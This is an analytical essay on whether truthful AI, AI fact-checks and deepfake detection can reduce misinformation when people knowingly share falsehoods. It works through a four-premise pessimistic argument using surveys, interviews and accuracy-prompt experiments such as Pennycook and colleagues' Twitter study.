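# Whether truthful AI can improve public knowledge when people knowingly share falsehoods

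## The question and the argument behind it

People share false claims on social media for different reasons. Some believe the claim, some never consider whether it is true, and others know it is false but share it anyway to side with a group, vent, joke or make a point. Researchers have proposed countering false claims with artificial intelligence, including chatbots that avoid stating falsehoods, automatic fact-checks, and software that detects faked images and video. All of these supply correct information, but it is unclear how much that can help when the person sharing a claim already knows it is false.

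In an invented example, three people share a post that falsely claims a senator voted to close half of the veterans' hospitals in her state. Ruth believes the claim when she shares it. Omar finds it outrageous and shares it without considering whether it is true. Petra follows the state's politics closely and knows that there was no such vote, but she shares the post because she detests the senator and wants her friends to know that she does.

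Suppose each of them has an AI system that is never wrong about such matters and that shows them the senator's voting record just before they share the post. If Ruth trusts the system, she stops believing the claim and probably doesn't share it. Omar may learn something too, though simply asking him whether the post was accurate might have been enough to make him look again. Petra already knew what the record shows, and she had reasons for sharing the post that didn't depend on whether it was true.

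The system could still affect people other than Petra. Some of her friends will believe the post unless a correction appears next to it. If they see a correction, Petra may find the post less worth sharing because she would look careless or dishonest to people whose opinion she values, though she may not mind.

### Misinformation, public epistemics and four outcomes

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the sharer's intention. The Consilience Project's *Glossary* has nearly the same definition, and uses "disinformation" for misinformation spread with intent to mislead. Other definitions depend on the sharer's state of mind. The British government's Online Media Literacy Strategy, as quoted in Diplomatic Courier's *Defining misinformation is critical to combatting it*, defines misinformation as "the inadvertent sharing of false information". By that standard Ruth spreads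 misinformation and Petra does not, although they share the same post. The communication scholar Alice Marwick also raises a practical difficulty, which is that people copy and remix material online so freely that nobody can reliably trace who made it, let alone what the maker intended. A definition that ignores intention avoids this difficulty, and leaves the question of how many sharers resemble Petra to be settled by evidence. Petra's conduct is knowing sharing, which means passing on a claim while believing that it is false or probably false.

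Public epistemics is how well a society forms, checks and shares beliefs, including whom it trusts and for what. The research organisation Forethought uses "collective epistemics" to mean much the same thing in *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals for AI tools. Trust matters because a population could hold mostly true beliefs by luck but be unable to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, which would leave it poorly equipped to recognise new false claims.

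Truthful AI might improve at least four things: what sharers believe, what readers believe, what circulates, and whom people trust. These often improve together, but one can improve without the others. If Ruth changes her mind after sharing the post but never deletes it, her belief has improved but the post still circulates. If a platform hides the post from everyone's feed, it circulates less, but Ruth still believes in the vote. A correction under a post can also inform readers even if the sharer's belief doesn't change and people keep sharing the post. In an interview in To Vima, the researcher David Rand describes bots on the social network Bluesky that reply to posts with an assessment of their accuracy. Both the person who wrote the post and other people who open the comments may see the reply.

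Trust is the hardest of the four to infer from the others. After seeing dozens of corrections, one reader might learn which accounts to ignore, while another might conclude that nothing online is worth believing. Both would reject the claim about the senator, but only the first would accept a true report about her the following week.

### Three remedies

Truthful AI, the most general of the remedies, means AI systems that avoid stating falsehoods, as judged by the facts rather than by what the system believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argued in *Truthful AI* (2021) that such systems could produce a better-informed populace and improve democratic decisions, and they suggested that platforms could flag or hide posts that a truthful system identified as false. AI fact-checking is narrower. A language model judges a specific claim and gives reasons, and Forethought imagines short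 notes of this sort next to questionable claims anywhere on the internet. Deepfake detection estimates whether a realistic image, audio clip or video was made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen, and a platform may then attach a label. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, quoted in The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, wrote in 2024 that researchers and journalists had warned for years that deepfakes might destroy what was left of shared reality.

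Hopes for these tools have grown as chatbots have become a common source of information. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, observes that the leading models converge on one view of reality and often keep to it even with people who would rather hear something else. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, discusses the essayist Dan Williams's thesis that language models, despite their faults, may be better for a democracy's information than social media is. If so, Ruth has a good deal to gain, but the benefit to Petra is less obvious because she already has the facts.

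### The pessimistic argument

Before current AI tools existed, Marwick (2018), in *Why Do People Share Fake News?*, raised the same doubt about human fact-checkers and media literacy campaigns, which she said rely on the assumption that people will not share news they know to be inaccurate. Her opening example is Verrit, a partisan American website launched in 2017 that gave every item an identification code so readers could confirm it was genuine. Hardly anyone shared the items, so there was little reason to forge them. Marwick thought the site was based on several debatable assumptions, including that people share political material to inform or persuade others. In her view, they often share it to express themselves and to show where they belong.

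She also gives a real example of someone like Petra. A friend of hers had a strongly conservative mother who posted false stories on Facebook, and the friend kept sending her articles that refuted them. Eventually the mother lost patience and shouted, "I don't care if it's false, I care that I hate Hillary Clinton", adding that she wanted everyone to know it. This is a second-hand story about one person, so it doesn't indicate how common such people are, but it does show that they exist and that a steady supply of accurate corrections from a trusted relative can fail completely. Daily Maverick (2026) retold the story to illustrate the same point. Luke Munn, a researcher in digital cultures, draws a broader conclusion in *The Missing Human in Misinformation Fixes*, a Scientific American opinion article where he rejects the assumption that more or better information can solve the problem.

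None of this depends on who does the checking. If the trouble with fact-checks was never their accuracy or their speed, then a faster and more accurate checker inherits it. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Much of the falsehood in circulation comes from people who know that it is false or do not care.
2. Truthful AI, AI fact-checking and deepfake detection do only one thing, which is to give people correct information.
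3. Correct information changes what people share only by changing what they believe.
4. Public epistemics cannot improve much unless sharing by people who know or do not care falls.

The conclusion is that the three remedies cannot improve public epistemics much.

### How the conclusion follows

Petra's case illustrates the argument. The remedies can influence her only by giving her correct information (premise 2). That information could change her sharing only by changing her belief about the vote (premise 3), which is already correct, so she shares as before. Someone who wrongly believes in the vote but would share the post either way also keeps sharing after being corrected, because the sharing never depended on the belief. The remedies therefore do not reduce this kind of sharing. Since public epistemics cannot improve much until such sharing falls (premise 4), the remedies cannot improve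 public epistemics much.

The conclusion follows without premise 1, but premise 1 makes premise 4 believable. If people like Petra accounted for a tiny part of the falsehood in circulation, it would be odd to hold that nothing could improve much until they stopped. Let *k* be the fraction of all shares of false posts that come from people who know the post is false or would share it regardless. Given premises 2 and 3, the remedies can remove at most 1 − *k* of those shares, and only if corrections reach and persuade everybody else. To take two illustrative values, a perfect AI could cut the sharing of falsehoods by a fifth if *k* were 0.8 and by nine tenths if *k* were 0.1. In the second case, there would be little reason for pessimism. Because *k* is a fraction of shares rather than of people, a few prolific accounts could make it large even if most people never knowingly share a falsehood.

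"Do not care" in premise 1 must mean that the truth would make no difference to the person even after some thought. Omar does not fit that description, because he did not consider whether the post was true. If he would have held it back after considering this, counting him with Petra inflates *k*. In premise 3, "what they believe" must mean what they believe about the claim itself. Petra might also come to believe that her friends have seen the correction. If beliefs like that counted, premise 3 would be nearly impossible to deny, but it would no longer follow that correct information would not change what she does.

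Showing that the argument's premise is false would remove one reason to expect the remedies to fail, but it would not show that they work. They might be inaccurate, people might distrust them, or hardly anyone might use them. Forethought itself concedes that most people will not look for such tools.

### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 is a claim about quantity, so refuting it would require showing that knowing and indifferent sharers account for only a small part of the false posts people share. Finding that people share many posts they would call false if asked does not establish the premise, because Omar does this too. A better test is to prompt people to think about accuracy without giving them any facts. If they then share fewer false posts, some of them were inattentive rather than indifferent. Surveys can also mislead, because a knowing sharer may claim to believe a story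 in order to support a side, and so appear sincere.

We can partly check premise 2 by looking at how the tools work. A platform that hides a post after an AI system has judged it false does more than inform people. So would what Forethought calls reliability tracking, a tool that would rate public figures on their past statements and attach warnings to those with poor records. A fact-check might also remind people like Omar that accuracy matters, whatever they learn from it about the senator. The pessimist can answer that these effects are additions to the remedies and that the core of each remedy is still information. Premise 2 fails in a way that matters only if the extra effects occur when people actually use the tools and are large enough to notice.

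The most interesting challenge to premise 3 comes from work on why people are honest. *How online misinformation works* (2025) attributes speakers' restraint, even when a lie would serve their immediate interest, to social policing, in which other people penalize unreliable speakers and reward reliable ones. Forethought expects most of the benefit of its proposed tools to come in a similar way, because people have less reason to lie when they know that lying will make them look bad. Correct information would then restrain Petra through its effect on her audience, without changing what she believes about the vote. An experiment could test this by recruiting people who already know that a post is false, varying only whether their friends will see a correction, and counting how many share it. If clearly fewer people shared the post when their friends would see the correction, that would refute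 premise 3. This result is not certain, because friends who detest the senator as much as Petra does may not hold the falsehood against her, and some may think better of her for it.

Premise 4 would fail if readers came to hold truer beliefs, or to place their trust better, while people kept knowingly sharing falsehoods at the same rate. A study could test this by comparing people who see a false post alone with people who see it with a correction, holding the number of posts constant. Measuring beliefs about the claim would not be enough, because a defender of the premise can point to harms that occur even when nobody is fooled. Forethought describes what it calls a low-honesty equilibrium, in which lying is so common that it draws no serious penalty and most people struggle to know what to trust. Petra's friends might all know that the vote never happened and still learn from her post that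 nobody in their circle minds a false accusation. To refute premise 4, a study would therefore have to track what readers trust over time, including whether they still believe accurate reports.

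## What counts as knowingly sharing a falsehood

The pessimistic argument begins with people who know that what they share is false or do not care whether it is. It is hard to estimate how much falsehood they share because "knowingly" covers several states of mind, which makes it difficult to decide who belongs in this group. An accurate correction would stop some of these people from sharing a falsehood but make no difference to others.

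### Six states of mind

Some people, like Petra, are certain that a claim is false and share it anyway. In *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked people why they would share headlines they had just judged to be false. One participant opposed legalizing marijuana and thought a false claim about the drug might "help instill fear in its users". This participant already believed the claim was false, so a fact-check would only have confirmed that belief.

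Other people share claims they think are only probably false. Suppose a man thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the senator voted to close the hospitals, and he shares the post in case she did. This still counts as knowing sharing. One participant gave the same reason for sharing a doubtful headline ("Just in case it is accurate"). It can be a good reason, since a one-in-five chance that the town's tap water is unsafe might well justify warning the neighbours. Unlike Petra, this man can learn something from a fact-check. If it convinces him that the vote almost certainly never happened, he no longer has a reason to share the post.

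An indifferent person would share the post whether or not the vote took place, and may not have formed a view about whether it did. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called talk that shows this disregard for the truth "bullshit". Omar doesn't belong in this group, because he was merely inattentive. An indifferent person can also believe the story they share. *Why Do People Share Political Information and Misinformation Online?* (Perach et al., 2023) reports interviews with Twitter users about false stories they had shared. One of them had thought the story was correct but saw little harm in sharing it even if it wasn't. A correction could change this person's mind about that story without stopping them from sharing another false one.

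A false post can also seem right in spirit. A veteran who has waited months for treatment may realise there was no vote but still find the post fair because he thinks the senator has done nothing for the hospitals. One of Jahanbakhsh's participants first marked a headline as inaccurate, then defended it because the man it was about didn't pay his taxes, which made it feel "accurate in a sense". The Association for Psychological Science's *Fake News Feels Less Immoral to Share When We've Seen It Before* mentions research in which people excused a blatant falsehood more readily after imagining how it could have been true. The voting record probably wouldn't bother the veteran much, but evidence that the senator had fought for the hospitals might.

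Jokes are harder to classify because only some of them depend on misleading people. If Petra's friends all know that the story is absurd, sharing it for a laugh misleads none of them, and a visible correction wouldn't spoil the joke. But one participant wanted to post a false headline to see how many people "no longer recognize satire". That joke works only if somebody believes the headline, so a visible correction would spoil it.

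Finally, a nurse at one of the hospitals might share the post with a comment explaining that it is false. She too is knowingly sharing a falsehood, but she would welcome a fact-check and would probably link to it. Her post can still do some harm because, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out, platforms may count a comment refuting a post as engagement and show the post to more people.

Petra and the indifferent person clearly count towards premise 1, and the veteran mostly does. The nurse and the man who shares just in case do not, even though both would have to answer yes if asked in a survey whether they had ever shared something they thought was false.

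### What a repost commits someone to

If a friend confronts Petra, she can reply that she never claimed anything because she only reposted someone else's words. Marsili takes this defence seriously in *Retweeting*, which compares two views of what a repost means when the user adds no comment and is not being ironic. One view is that reposting is a way of agreeing, like replying "True that!" The other is that it resembles quotation and only draws followers' attention to the fact that someone made a claim.

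People usually read reposts as agreement, and usually mean them that way. But Marsili argues that readers assume this agreement by default and that it is not part of what a repost means, because a user can take it back without contradiction. In October 2019 Donald Trump retweeted a user who claimed that only Democrats were interfering in American elections. If challenged, Trump could have answered that he merely wanted to start a discussion, which might have been hard to believe but would have made sense. By contrast, a person who says "I agree that peas are legumes" cannot then deny believing it without contradiction. Users can even disclaim agreement in advance, as journalists do when they write in their profiles that a retweet is not an endorsement.

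In the later chapter *How online misinformation works*, Marsili adds that the norms for reposting are also unsettled. People broadly agree that they should not lie or break promises, but not on how much they should check before reposting. Both uncertainties give sharers deniability, because they can disown a message without contradicting themselves, even if they are insincere. When an interviewer asked Trump why he had retweeted invented crime statistics from a neo-Nazi account, he answered, "All it was is a retweet. It wasn't from me." Reposting also takes a single click, and retweets make up about half of what people post on Twitter.

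This deniability probably has drawbacks for the sharer. Marsili expects reposts to persuade readers less than original posts do, and to earn the sharer less credit when the content is good. *Posting and Reposting* describes four studies that test such assumptions by comparing people who post false content with people who repost it, and people who make a false claim offline with people who report someone else's. Marsili's chapter cites recent experiments as tentative support for the claims that reposting does less damage to the sharer's reputation and influences readers less.

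If lying means asserting something one believes to be false, Petra may not have lied by reposting the claim, though she would have if she had typed it herself. She still knowingly shared a falsehood, because sharing a claim doesn't require vouching for it. This difference could affect surveys, because people who see a repost as someone else's statement may not think of it when a researcher asks what false information they have shared. It also affects how much a correction can embarrass a sharer, since Petra can accept that the fact-check is right and still maintain that it has nothing to do with her.

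### How many people admit to it

*Who knowingly shares false political information online?* (Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues, 2023) reports the figure most directly relevant to premise 1. In a survey of 2,001 American adults in May and June 2022, 14% agreed or strongly agreed that they share political information on social media "even though I believe it may be false".

The wording makes this number hard to interpret. In their summary, Littrell and colleagues describe these people as sharing information they believe *is* false, which is much stronger than believing it *may be*. A cautious person who thinks any breaking news may turn out to be wrong could honestly agree with the statement, and so could the nurse. Agreement also doesn't show how often people do this. Littrell and colleagues write that agreement reflects at best a carefree disregard for the truth and at worst lying, but even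 the milder description seems unfair to someone who shares a plausible report despite having some doubts.

A British survey covered something closer to Petra's case. According to Loughborough University, 17.3 percent admitted to sharing news that they thought was made up when they shared it. The opening of the university's press release implies that this is a percentage of all respondents, who were 2,005 adults chosen to represent the British population, but its list of findings implies that it is a percentage only of people who share news. The second reading is more plausible. According to the same release, 31 percent of British social media users share news at least once a month. If those are the news sharers in question, only about 5 percent of social media users admitted to this.

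Perach et al. also surveyed 470 Americans who share political material online, and modelled how their motives related to what they had shared. In the model, someone with average scores on every motive had about a 9 percent chance of reporting that they had ever deliberately shared false political information, compared with about 27 percent for sharing it by accident. People who said they share material to expose falsehoods were no more likely than others to report deliberate sharing, so most deliberate sharers do not seem to be debunkers like the nurse. Outright indifference to the truth was also rare, or at least rarely admitted. "Because the truth does not matter" received one of the lowest average ratings among the reported reasons for sharing political material.

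All of these figures depend on what people say about their general habits. Perach et al. instead interviewed people about particular posts. They found Twitter users who had recently shared one of 23 stories disputed by fact-checking websites, and asked them why they had shared it and whether they had thought it was correct. Forty-three said they had believed the story, six said they had thought it was false, six said its truth did not matter, and five gave no clear answer. (These add up to 60, although the analysis covered 59 people.) So about a fifth said they had known the story was false or did not care whether it was true. This share is probably too low, because only 2.6 percent of the 2,300 invited users took part, and people who had knowingly spread a false story had little reason to discuss it with academics for a £10 voucher.

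Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 1,668 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, showed them up to ten headlines each and asked whether they would share them. Some participants first had to judge whether each headline was accurate, and their average sharing score for headlines they judged false was 6 percent. The score was 5 percent among people who also had to explain their judgement, and 4 percent among those who had to both explain it and fill in a checklist of reasons. These scores count "maybe" as half of a "yes", so a score of 5 percent could mean that one answer in ten was "maybe" and none was "yes".

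Low scores like these don't prove that *k*, the fraction of false shares that come from people who know the claim is false or do not care, is equally low. Suppose people see 100 false headlines. They recognise 70 as false and share 5 percent of those, but they believe the other 30 and share 25 percent of those. On average, they will share 3.5 headlines they recognised as false and 7.5 they believed, so they will have recognised nearly a third of the headlines they share as false.

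The number falls again when people's reasons are taken into account. The most common reason was that the story was entertaining or that it would be amusing to see who believed it (22 percent). Another 17 percent wanted to start a debate. But 20 percent would share the headline only after checking it, 11 percent wanted to tell people that it was false, 10 percent wanted help with checking it, and 9 percent thought that friends should know in case it was true. These last four reasons make up half of the total, and in each case the person cared whether the headline was true. Only 1 percent wanted to use a claim they had marked as false to advance their own view, as the opponent of marijuana did. That figure may be too low, since the motive is unflattering to admit.

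### Careless and joking answers

Some of the 14 percent in the American survey may not have been answering seriously. People who agreed that they share possibly false information were much more likely to want to run for political office (a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but barely more likely to follow politics (0.05). They were also more likely to report taking part in political violence (0.46) and to feel warmly towards the QAnon conspiracy movement (0.45) and Vladimir Putin (0.40). They felt slightly warmer towards both Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and towards both main parties.

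Random answers would produce much the same pattern, though such people may exist. Most people give Putin a very low rating, so someone who picks ratings at random will usually seem fonder of him than average. That person also has about a 40 percent chance of agreeing with the statement about sharing false information, because two of its five answer options count as agreement. Random answers therefore create correlations among all the things that few people sincerely report, and have much less effect on common things, such as following politics. Outrageous answers given as a joke would have a similar effect.

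To guard against this, Littrell and colleagues used six attention checks to screen out careless respondents and removed people who finished in less than half the typical time. They think the true rate may be higher than 14 percent, since people who spread falsehoods may also lie about it in surveys. They note that similar proportions of people admit to other kinds of dishonesty, such as the 14.1 percent in one study who said they told at least one big lie a day. They also argue that the correlations make sense, because people who agreed with the statement were more likely to admit to manipulating others (0.43) and to using deceit to get their way (0.35). These people also scored higher on a measure of need for chaos, the wish to see the political and social order disrupted.

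The attention checks, which catch people who do not read the questions, are the strongest part of this defence, but they would miss someone who reads carefully and answers as a joke. The match with daily lying is weak evidence, because telling a big lie every day differs greatly from sometimes sharing a doubtful post. The correlations are also inconclusive, since both real troublemakers and careless respondents would produce them.

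A rough calculation shows how much random answers could matter. If a fraction *c* of people answer at random and a fraction *p* of the others sincerely agree, then the fraction who appear to agree is 0.4*c* + *p*(1 − *c*). If that total is 0.14, the sincere rate is about 11 percent when a tenth of the answers are random and about 5 percent when a quarter are. A quarter is possible in online research. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues discarded 5,403 of 21,113 responses as spam after reading what participants had written. However, their participants came from a different source, and Littrell's checks had presumably removed many careless people, so the true rate is probably closer to 11 percent than to 5.

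### The accounts that share the most

Even a perfect survey of this kind would count people, whereas premise 1 is about how much falsehood they circulate. Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019), in *Less than you think*, counted what people posted. They searched Facebook data from 1,191 Americans who had taken a survey during the 2016 election campaign for links to websites on a journalist's list of fake news publishers. Only 101 people, or 8.5 percent, had posted any. Most of these had posted a single article, but 13 had posted at least five, and one of those had posted 50. These counts imply that 13 people, about 1 percent of the sample, posted between 49 and 69 percent of all the fake news articles. Marsili's chapter cites several other studies with similar findings, including an analysis of Twitter by Grinberg and colleagues (2019).

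At that rate, a survey of 2,001 people would include about 22 heavy sharers. The 14 percent who agreed with Littrell's statement were about 280 people, so most of them cannot have been heavy sharers. The percentage would have been nearly the same however the 22 had answered.

Guess and colleagues did not measure whether the people who shared the most fake news knew it was false. They found that people over 65 posted nearly seven times as many fake news articles as the youngest group, after adjusting for ideology, education and the number of links people posted. They suggest this may be because older people are less skilled at judging online sources or because memory declines with age. If either explanation is right, many of these people shared falsehoods by mistake. In the Loughborough survey, by contrast, the news sharers who admitted to passing on inaccurate or made-up news tended to be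 younger. The people who admit to sharing falsehoods may therefore be largely different from the people who share the most, although the studies took place in different countries and older people may be less willing to admit it.

Some heavy sharers may also know that the stories they share are false. Littrell and colleagues note that people who create fake news often do it for advertising revenue, and these people are unlikely to believe the stories they invent. Half of the Facebook users in Guess's survey declined to share their data, and anyone deliberately spreading falsehoods had more reason than most to decline.

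The Facebook counts show that *k* depends heavily on whether the 13 heavy sharers believed what they posted. Suppose one in ten of the fake articles posted by the lighter sharers came from someone who knew the article was false or did not care whether it was. Then *k* would be between 3 and 5 percent if all 13 heavy sharers believed what they posted, and between 54 and 72 percent if all 13 knew or did not care. Premise 1 would be false in the first case and true in the second, but surveys of ordinary users would give almost the same results in both.

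Premise 1 is therefore unproven. Knowing sharers exist and are probably a minority of the people who share falsehoods, but these studies don't show whether they account for much of what circulates. Finding out would require interviews about particular posts, like those of Perach et al., with a sample that represents the heaviest sharers in proportion to how much they post. Interviewers would also need to ask what people would have done had they learned the truth first, to avoid counting people like the nurse and the man who shared just in case as knowing sharers.

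## Inattention to accuracy

Omar and Petra both shared a post that they would call false if asked, so their behavior looks the same. But Omar, unlike Petra, might not have shared it if he had first considered whether it was true.

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, argued that people like Omar share many of the falsehoods that others attribute to people like Petra. They compared three explanations. On the confusion account, people mistake a falsehood for the truth, as Ruth does. On the preference account, they care about something else, such as their party, more than accuracy, and share the falsehood knowingly. On the inattention account, they care about accuracy but forget to consider it because social media draws their attention to other things, such as pleasing their followers.

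### Judging and sharing

In their first experiment, Pennycook and colleagues showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines taken from social media. Half were true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party. They asked a randomly chosen group of participants whether each headline was accurate, and the others whether they would consider sharing it.

Participants rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, but were only 5.9 points more willing to share them. When a headline favoured the participant's own party, accuracy ratings rose by 10.1 points and willingness to share rose by 19.3. One false headline announced the arrest of more than 500 "Migrant Caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 15.7 percent of Republicans judged it accurate, but 51.1 percent would consider sharing it.

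Confusion cannot explain a gap of 35 points, but preference can, since many Republicans may have known that the story was false and liked it anyway. Pennycook and colleagues counter that when they asked participants how important it was to share only accurate news, the most common answer was "extremely important". In a separate survey of 401 people, respondents also rated accuracy as more important than whether a post was surprising, interesting, funny or in line with their politics. These answers are weak evidence, because few people would tell a researcher that they don't mind spreading falsehoods. A more informative test is to change what people are thinking about and see whether they share different things.

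### A model of limited attention

The supplement to *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* sets out the inattention account as a formula. With slightly simplified notation, the benefit that a person expects from sharing a post *x* is

U(x) = −a₁β₁F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + aₙβₙCₙ(x)

F(x) is how false the post seems to the person, from 0 for completely true to 1 for completely false. C₂(x) to Cₙ(x) are its other features, such as how well it fits the person's politics or how funny it is. Each β is a preference. β₁ is how much the person dislikes sharing falsehoods, and the other βs are how much they care about each of the other features. Each *a* stands for attention to one feature and equals 1 if the person considers that feature and 0 if they don't. The higher U(x) is, the more likely the person is to share the post. In the simplest version, they share it whenever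 U(x) is above zero.

Standard economic models in effect set every *a* to 1, so people weigh everything they care about. Pennycook and colleagues assume instead that people can consider only a few features at once. They apply the model to three features (falsity, political fit and humour) and let people consider two at a time. Preferences stay fixed, but the situation affects which two come to mind.

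Suppose the post about the senator is also a joke at her expense, and it scores 1 on all three features. Omar's (invented) preferences are 1 for accuracy, 0.8 for politics and 0.3 for humour. If he considers only politics and humour, U is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and he shares the post. If he considers only accuracy and politics, U is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 and he doesn't. Petra's preference for politics is 2, so when she considers accuracy and politics, U is −1 + 2 = 1 and she still shares the post. A reminder about accuracy should therefore stop Omar from sharing the post, but not Petra.

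That prediction has exceptions. If the reminder makes Petra consider accuracy and humour but not politics, U is −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, and she doesn't share the post either. The model predicts no effect at all only for someone who cares less about accuracy than about each of the other features. A drop in sharing after a reminder is therefore good evidence that people care somewhat about accuracy, but it doesn't prove that they care about it more than about politics.

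### What a reminder does

Pennycook and colleagues tested the prediction with accuracy prompts, which are short messages or questions that make people think about accuracy before they share. In two experiments with 1,507 participants in total, they asked some people to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline, supposedly to help prepare another study. Everyone then said how likely they would be to share 24 other headlines. Rating the unrelated headline lowered willingness to share false headlines by 0.055 in one experiment and 0.058 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1, and left willingness to share true ones unchanged.

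Sharing discernment, the rate at which people share true items minus the rate at which they share false ones, rose from about 0.05 to about 0.11. It more than doubled mainly because it started so low. In a third experiment, asking whether a headline was funny had no such effect, so answering just any question first doesn't explain the improvement. The prompts also reduced sharing most for the headlines that seemed least plausible, as one would expect if people were applying their own judgement.

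Pennycook and colleagues then estimated the preferences and attention levels that best fit the results. With the weight on accuracy fixed at 1, the estimated weight on politics was below 1 in one experiment and not clearly different from 1 in another. Without a prompt, people considered accuracy about 40 percent of the time in the first of these experiments and 60 percent in the second.

These estimates describe one average person. A population in which most people resemble Omar and a minority resemble Petra could produce the same averages, so the model's fit is weak evidence of how large that minority is. The attention figures also depend heavily on the model's assumptions. An alternative version that assumes people are more likely to notice the features they care about fits the data equally well and gives the same preferences, but the 40 percent figure falls to 7 percent.

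### Dividing up a hundred shares

Another experiment addresses the size of the minority more directly. Some participants had to judge whether each headline was accurate immediately before deciding whether to share it, while a control group only decided whether to share. The main analysis covered 398 people who said they would consider sharing political content.

Imagine that the control group shares 100 false headlines. A group of the same size that has to judge accuracy first shares only 49 of them. Pennycook and colleagues attribute the 51 missing shares to inattention. Of the remaining 49, participants had rated 33 as accurate, which suggests confusion, and 16 as inaccurate, which suggests preference. In symbols, if the control group shares a fraction *S*₀ of the false headlines, the other group shares a fraction *S*₁, and *r* is the proportion of the latter group's shares that they rated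 as accurate, then

- inattention = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀
- confusion = r × S₁ / S₀
- preference = (1 − r) × S₁ / S₀

The samples were small, so there is considerable uncertainty, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 38 to 62 for inattention, 25 to 42 for confusion and 11 to 22 for preference. Pennycook and colleagues thought of this analysis only after running the experiment, although they got very similar results when they analysed the two rounds of data separately.

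The subtraction assumes that having to judge a headline affects sharing only by directing attention to accuracy. But a participant who has just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to add that she would share it, even if she would do so at home. Psychologists call this a demand effect, because people respond to what they think the researcher wants. The question may also remind participants that other people disapprove of spreading falsehoods. Either pressure could stop Petra from saying she would share the headline, and the formula would then count her among the 51 even though she was never inattentive.

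If 20 of the 51 held back for such reasons, inattention would account for 31 of the original 100 shares and preference for 36. If all 51 did, preference would account for 67. So for these participants and headlines, *k*, the fraction of false shares that come from people who know or do not care, is between about 16 and 67 percent. Even these limits are approximate, because some of the 33 may have called a headline accurate to excuse sharing it, or might have shared it whatever they believed, and some of the 16 may have wanted to debunk the headline, as the nurse did.

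One reply to the worry about social pressure is that participants who rated only one unrelated headline had little reason to connect it with the sharing questions that followed. They also did not say afterwards that accuracy mattered more to them or to their friends. Another reply is that social norms seem to have little effect on their own. *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* reports an experiment with 9,070 Americans in which some participants were told that over 80 percent of past respondents thought it important to consider accuracy before sharing. This did not measurably improve their discernment.

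Both replies work better as a defence of the light prompts than of the figure of 51. Across many experiments, light prompts have cut the sharing of false headlines by about a tenth, not by half. Perhaps a single question at the start draws attention to accuracy only some of the time, while a question before every headline does so reliably. The repeated question may also add pressure. The design can't separate these two effects, so the true figure for inattention could be well below 51 even if the account is broadly right.

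The split also depends on the headlines. In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, participants believed only 18.2 percent of the false headlines that suited their own side, whereas in the COVID-19 experiment, people who only judged accuracy rated 40.9 percent of the false headlines as accurate. When falsehoods are that convincing, confusion probably explains more of the sharing and a reminder probably prevents less of it, because thinking about accuracy can stop people from sharing a claim only if they already suspect it is false.

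### The Twitter experiment

These participants all answered hypothetical questions. Headlines that people say they would share tend to get more shares on Twitter, but Pennycook and colleagues also tested a prompt on real behaviour. They found Twitter users who had retweeted links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rated as highly untrustworthy, and followed them from accounts with innocuous names such as "CookingBot". The experiment covered 5,379 users who followed back. On a randomly chosen day, each user received a private message asking how accurate a non-political headline was. Pennycook and colleagues compared what users shared in the 24 hours after the message with what was shared by users who had not yet received it.

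The message slightly improved the quality of the news that people shared. Fact-checkers scored Infowars 0.02, Breitbart 0.16, Fox News 0.39 and the New York Times 0.93. The average source people shared had scored 0.34 before the message, which raised this by 0.007, or by about 0.016 excluding days when users would not have shared any rated news. The estimate is conservative because many users probably never read the message. The difference between the number of mainstream links people posted and the number of fake or highly partisan ones was also 2.8 times as large after the message.

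A demand effect probably doesn't explain the improvement, because users didn't know they were in a study. The improvement appeared only in retweets without comment, which take little thought, and not in posts where users had written something themselves. That fits the inattention account, though a stranger's question about accuracy may also have made some users think about how they looked to others.

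Pennycook and colleagues dropped the analyses they had registered in advance after realising that these mishandled days on which people posted no news. They instead ran 192 analyses, 82 percent of which showed a significant improvement. They measured the quality of websites rather than the truth of particular stories. In one of the three rounds, they also excluded anyone who had posted more than 30 links to rated news sites in the previous two weeks, to avoid automated accounts. This probably removed some of the most prolific human sharers, who most affect the size of *k*.

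### Replications

The same research group later pooled all 20 accuracy prompt experiments it had run with American participants between 2017 and 2020, whatever their results. Among 26,863 participants, prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by 10 percent, from 0.341 to 0.309, and had no clear effect on true ones. The effect lasted throughout sessions of 20 to 30 headlines. In the studies that included attention checks, the prompts had no effect on the third of participants who failed most of the checks, as one would expect if prompts work only when people notice them.

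Including every study removes the risk that the group published only its successes, but it doesn't show that other researchers would get the same result. Roozenbeek et al. (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions*, repeated an earlier experiment by Pennycook's group on headlines about COVID-19. They found no effect with 701 participants. As planned in advance, they then recruited 882 more, and the combined sample showed a small effect. Discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it, compared with 2.8 times in the original. The result was significant (p = 0.017), but they did not correct that figure for testing the data twice.

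Roozenbeek et al. suggest that the effect may have been weaker because people had become warier of false claims about the virus, because the headlines and survey company were partly different, or because the prompt wears off after the first few headlines. Their data gave only borderline support for the last explanation. They confirmed that the prompt worked best on headlines that seemed least accurate (a correlation of 0.57), as the inattention account predicts. FORRT's *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists this attempt and another in Kyrgyzstan, India and the United States, and classes both results as mixed. A separate experiment in 16 countries gave broadly positive results, with the largest effects where people's sharing differed most from their accuracy judgements.

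Researchers also disputed whether accuracy prompts work on conservatives. If partisan hostility drives much of the sharing of false news, prompts might fail among the people who share the most of it, who are disproportionately conservative in American data. Roozenbeek et al. found a significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans. However, the difference between the groups was not itself significant, so the result is compatible with an equal effect in both.

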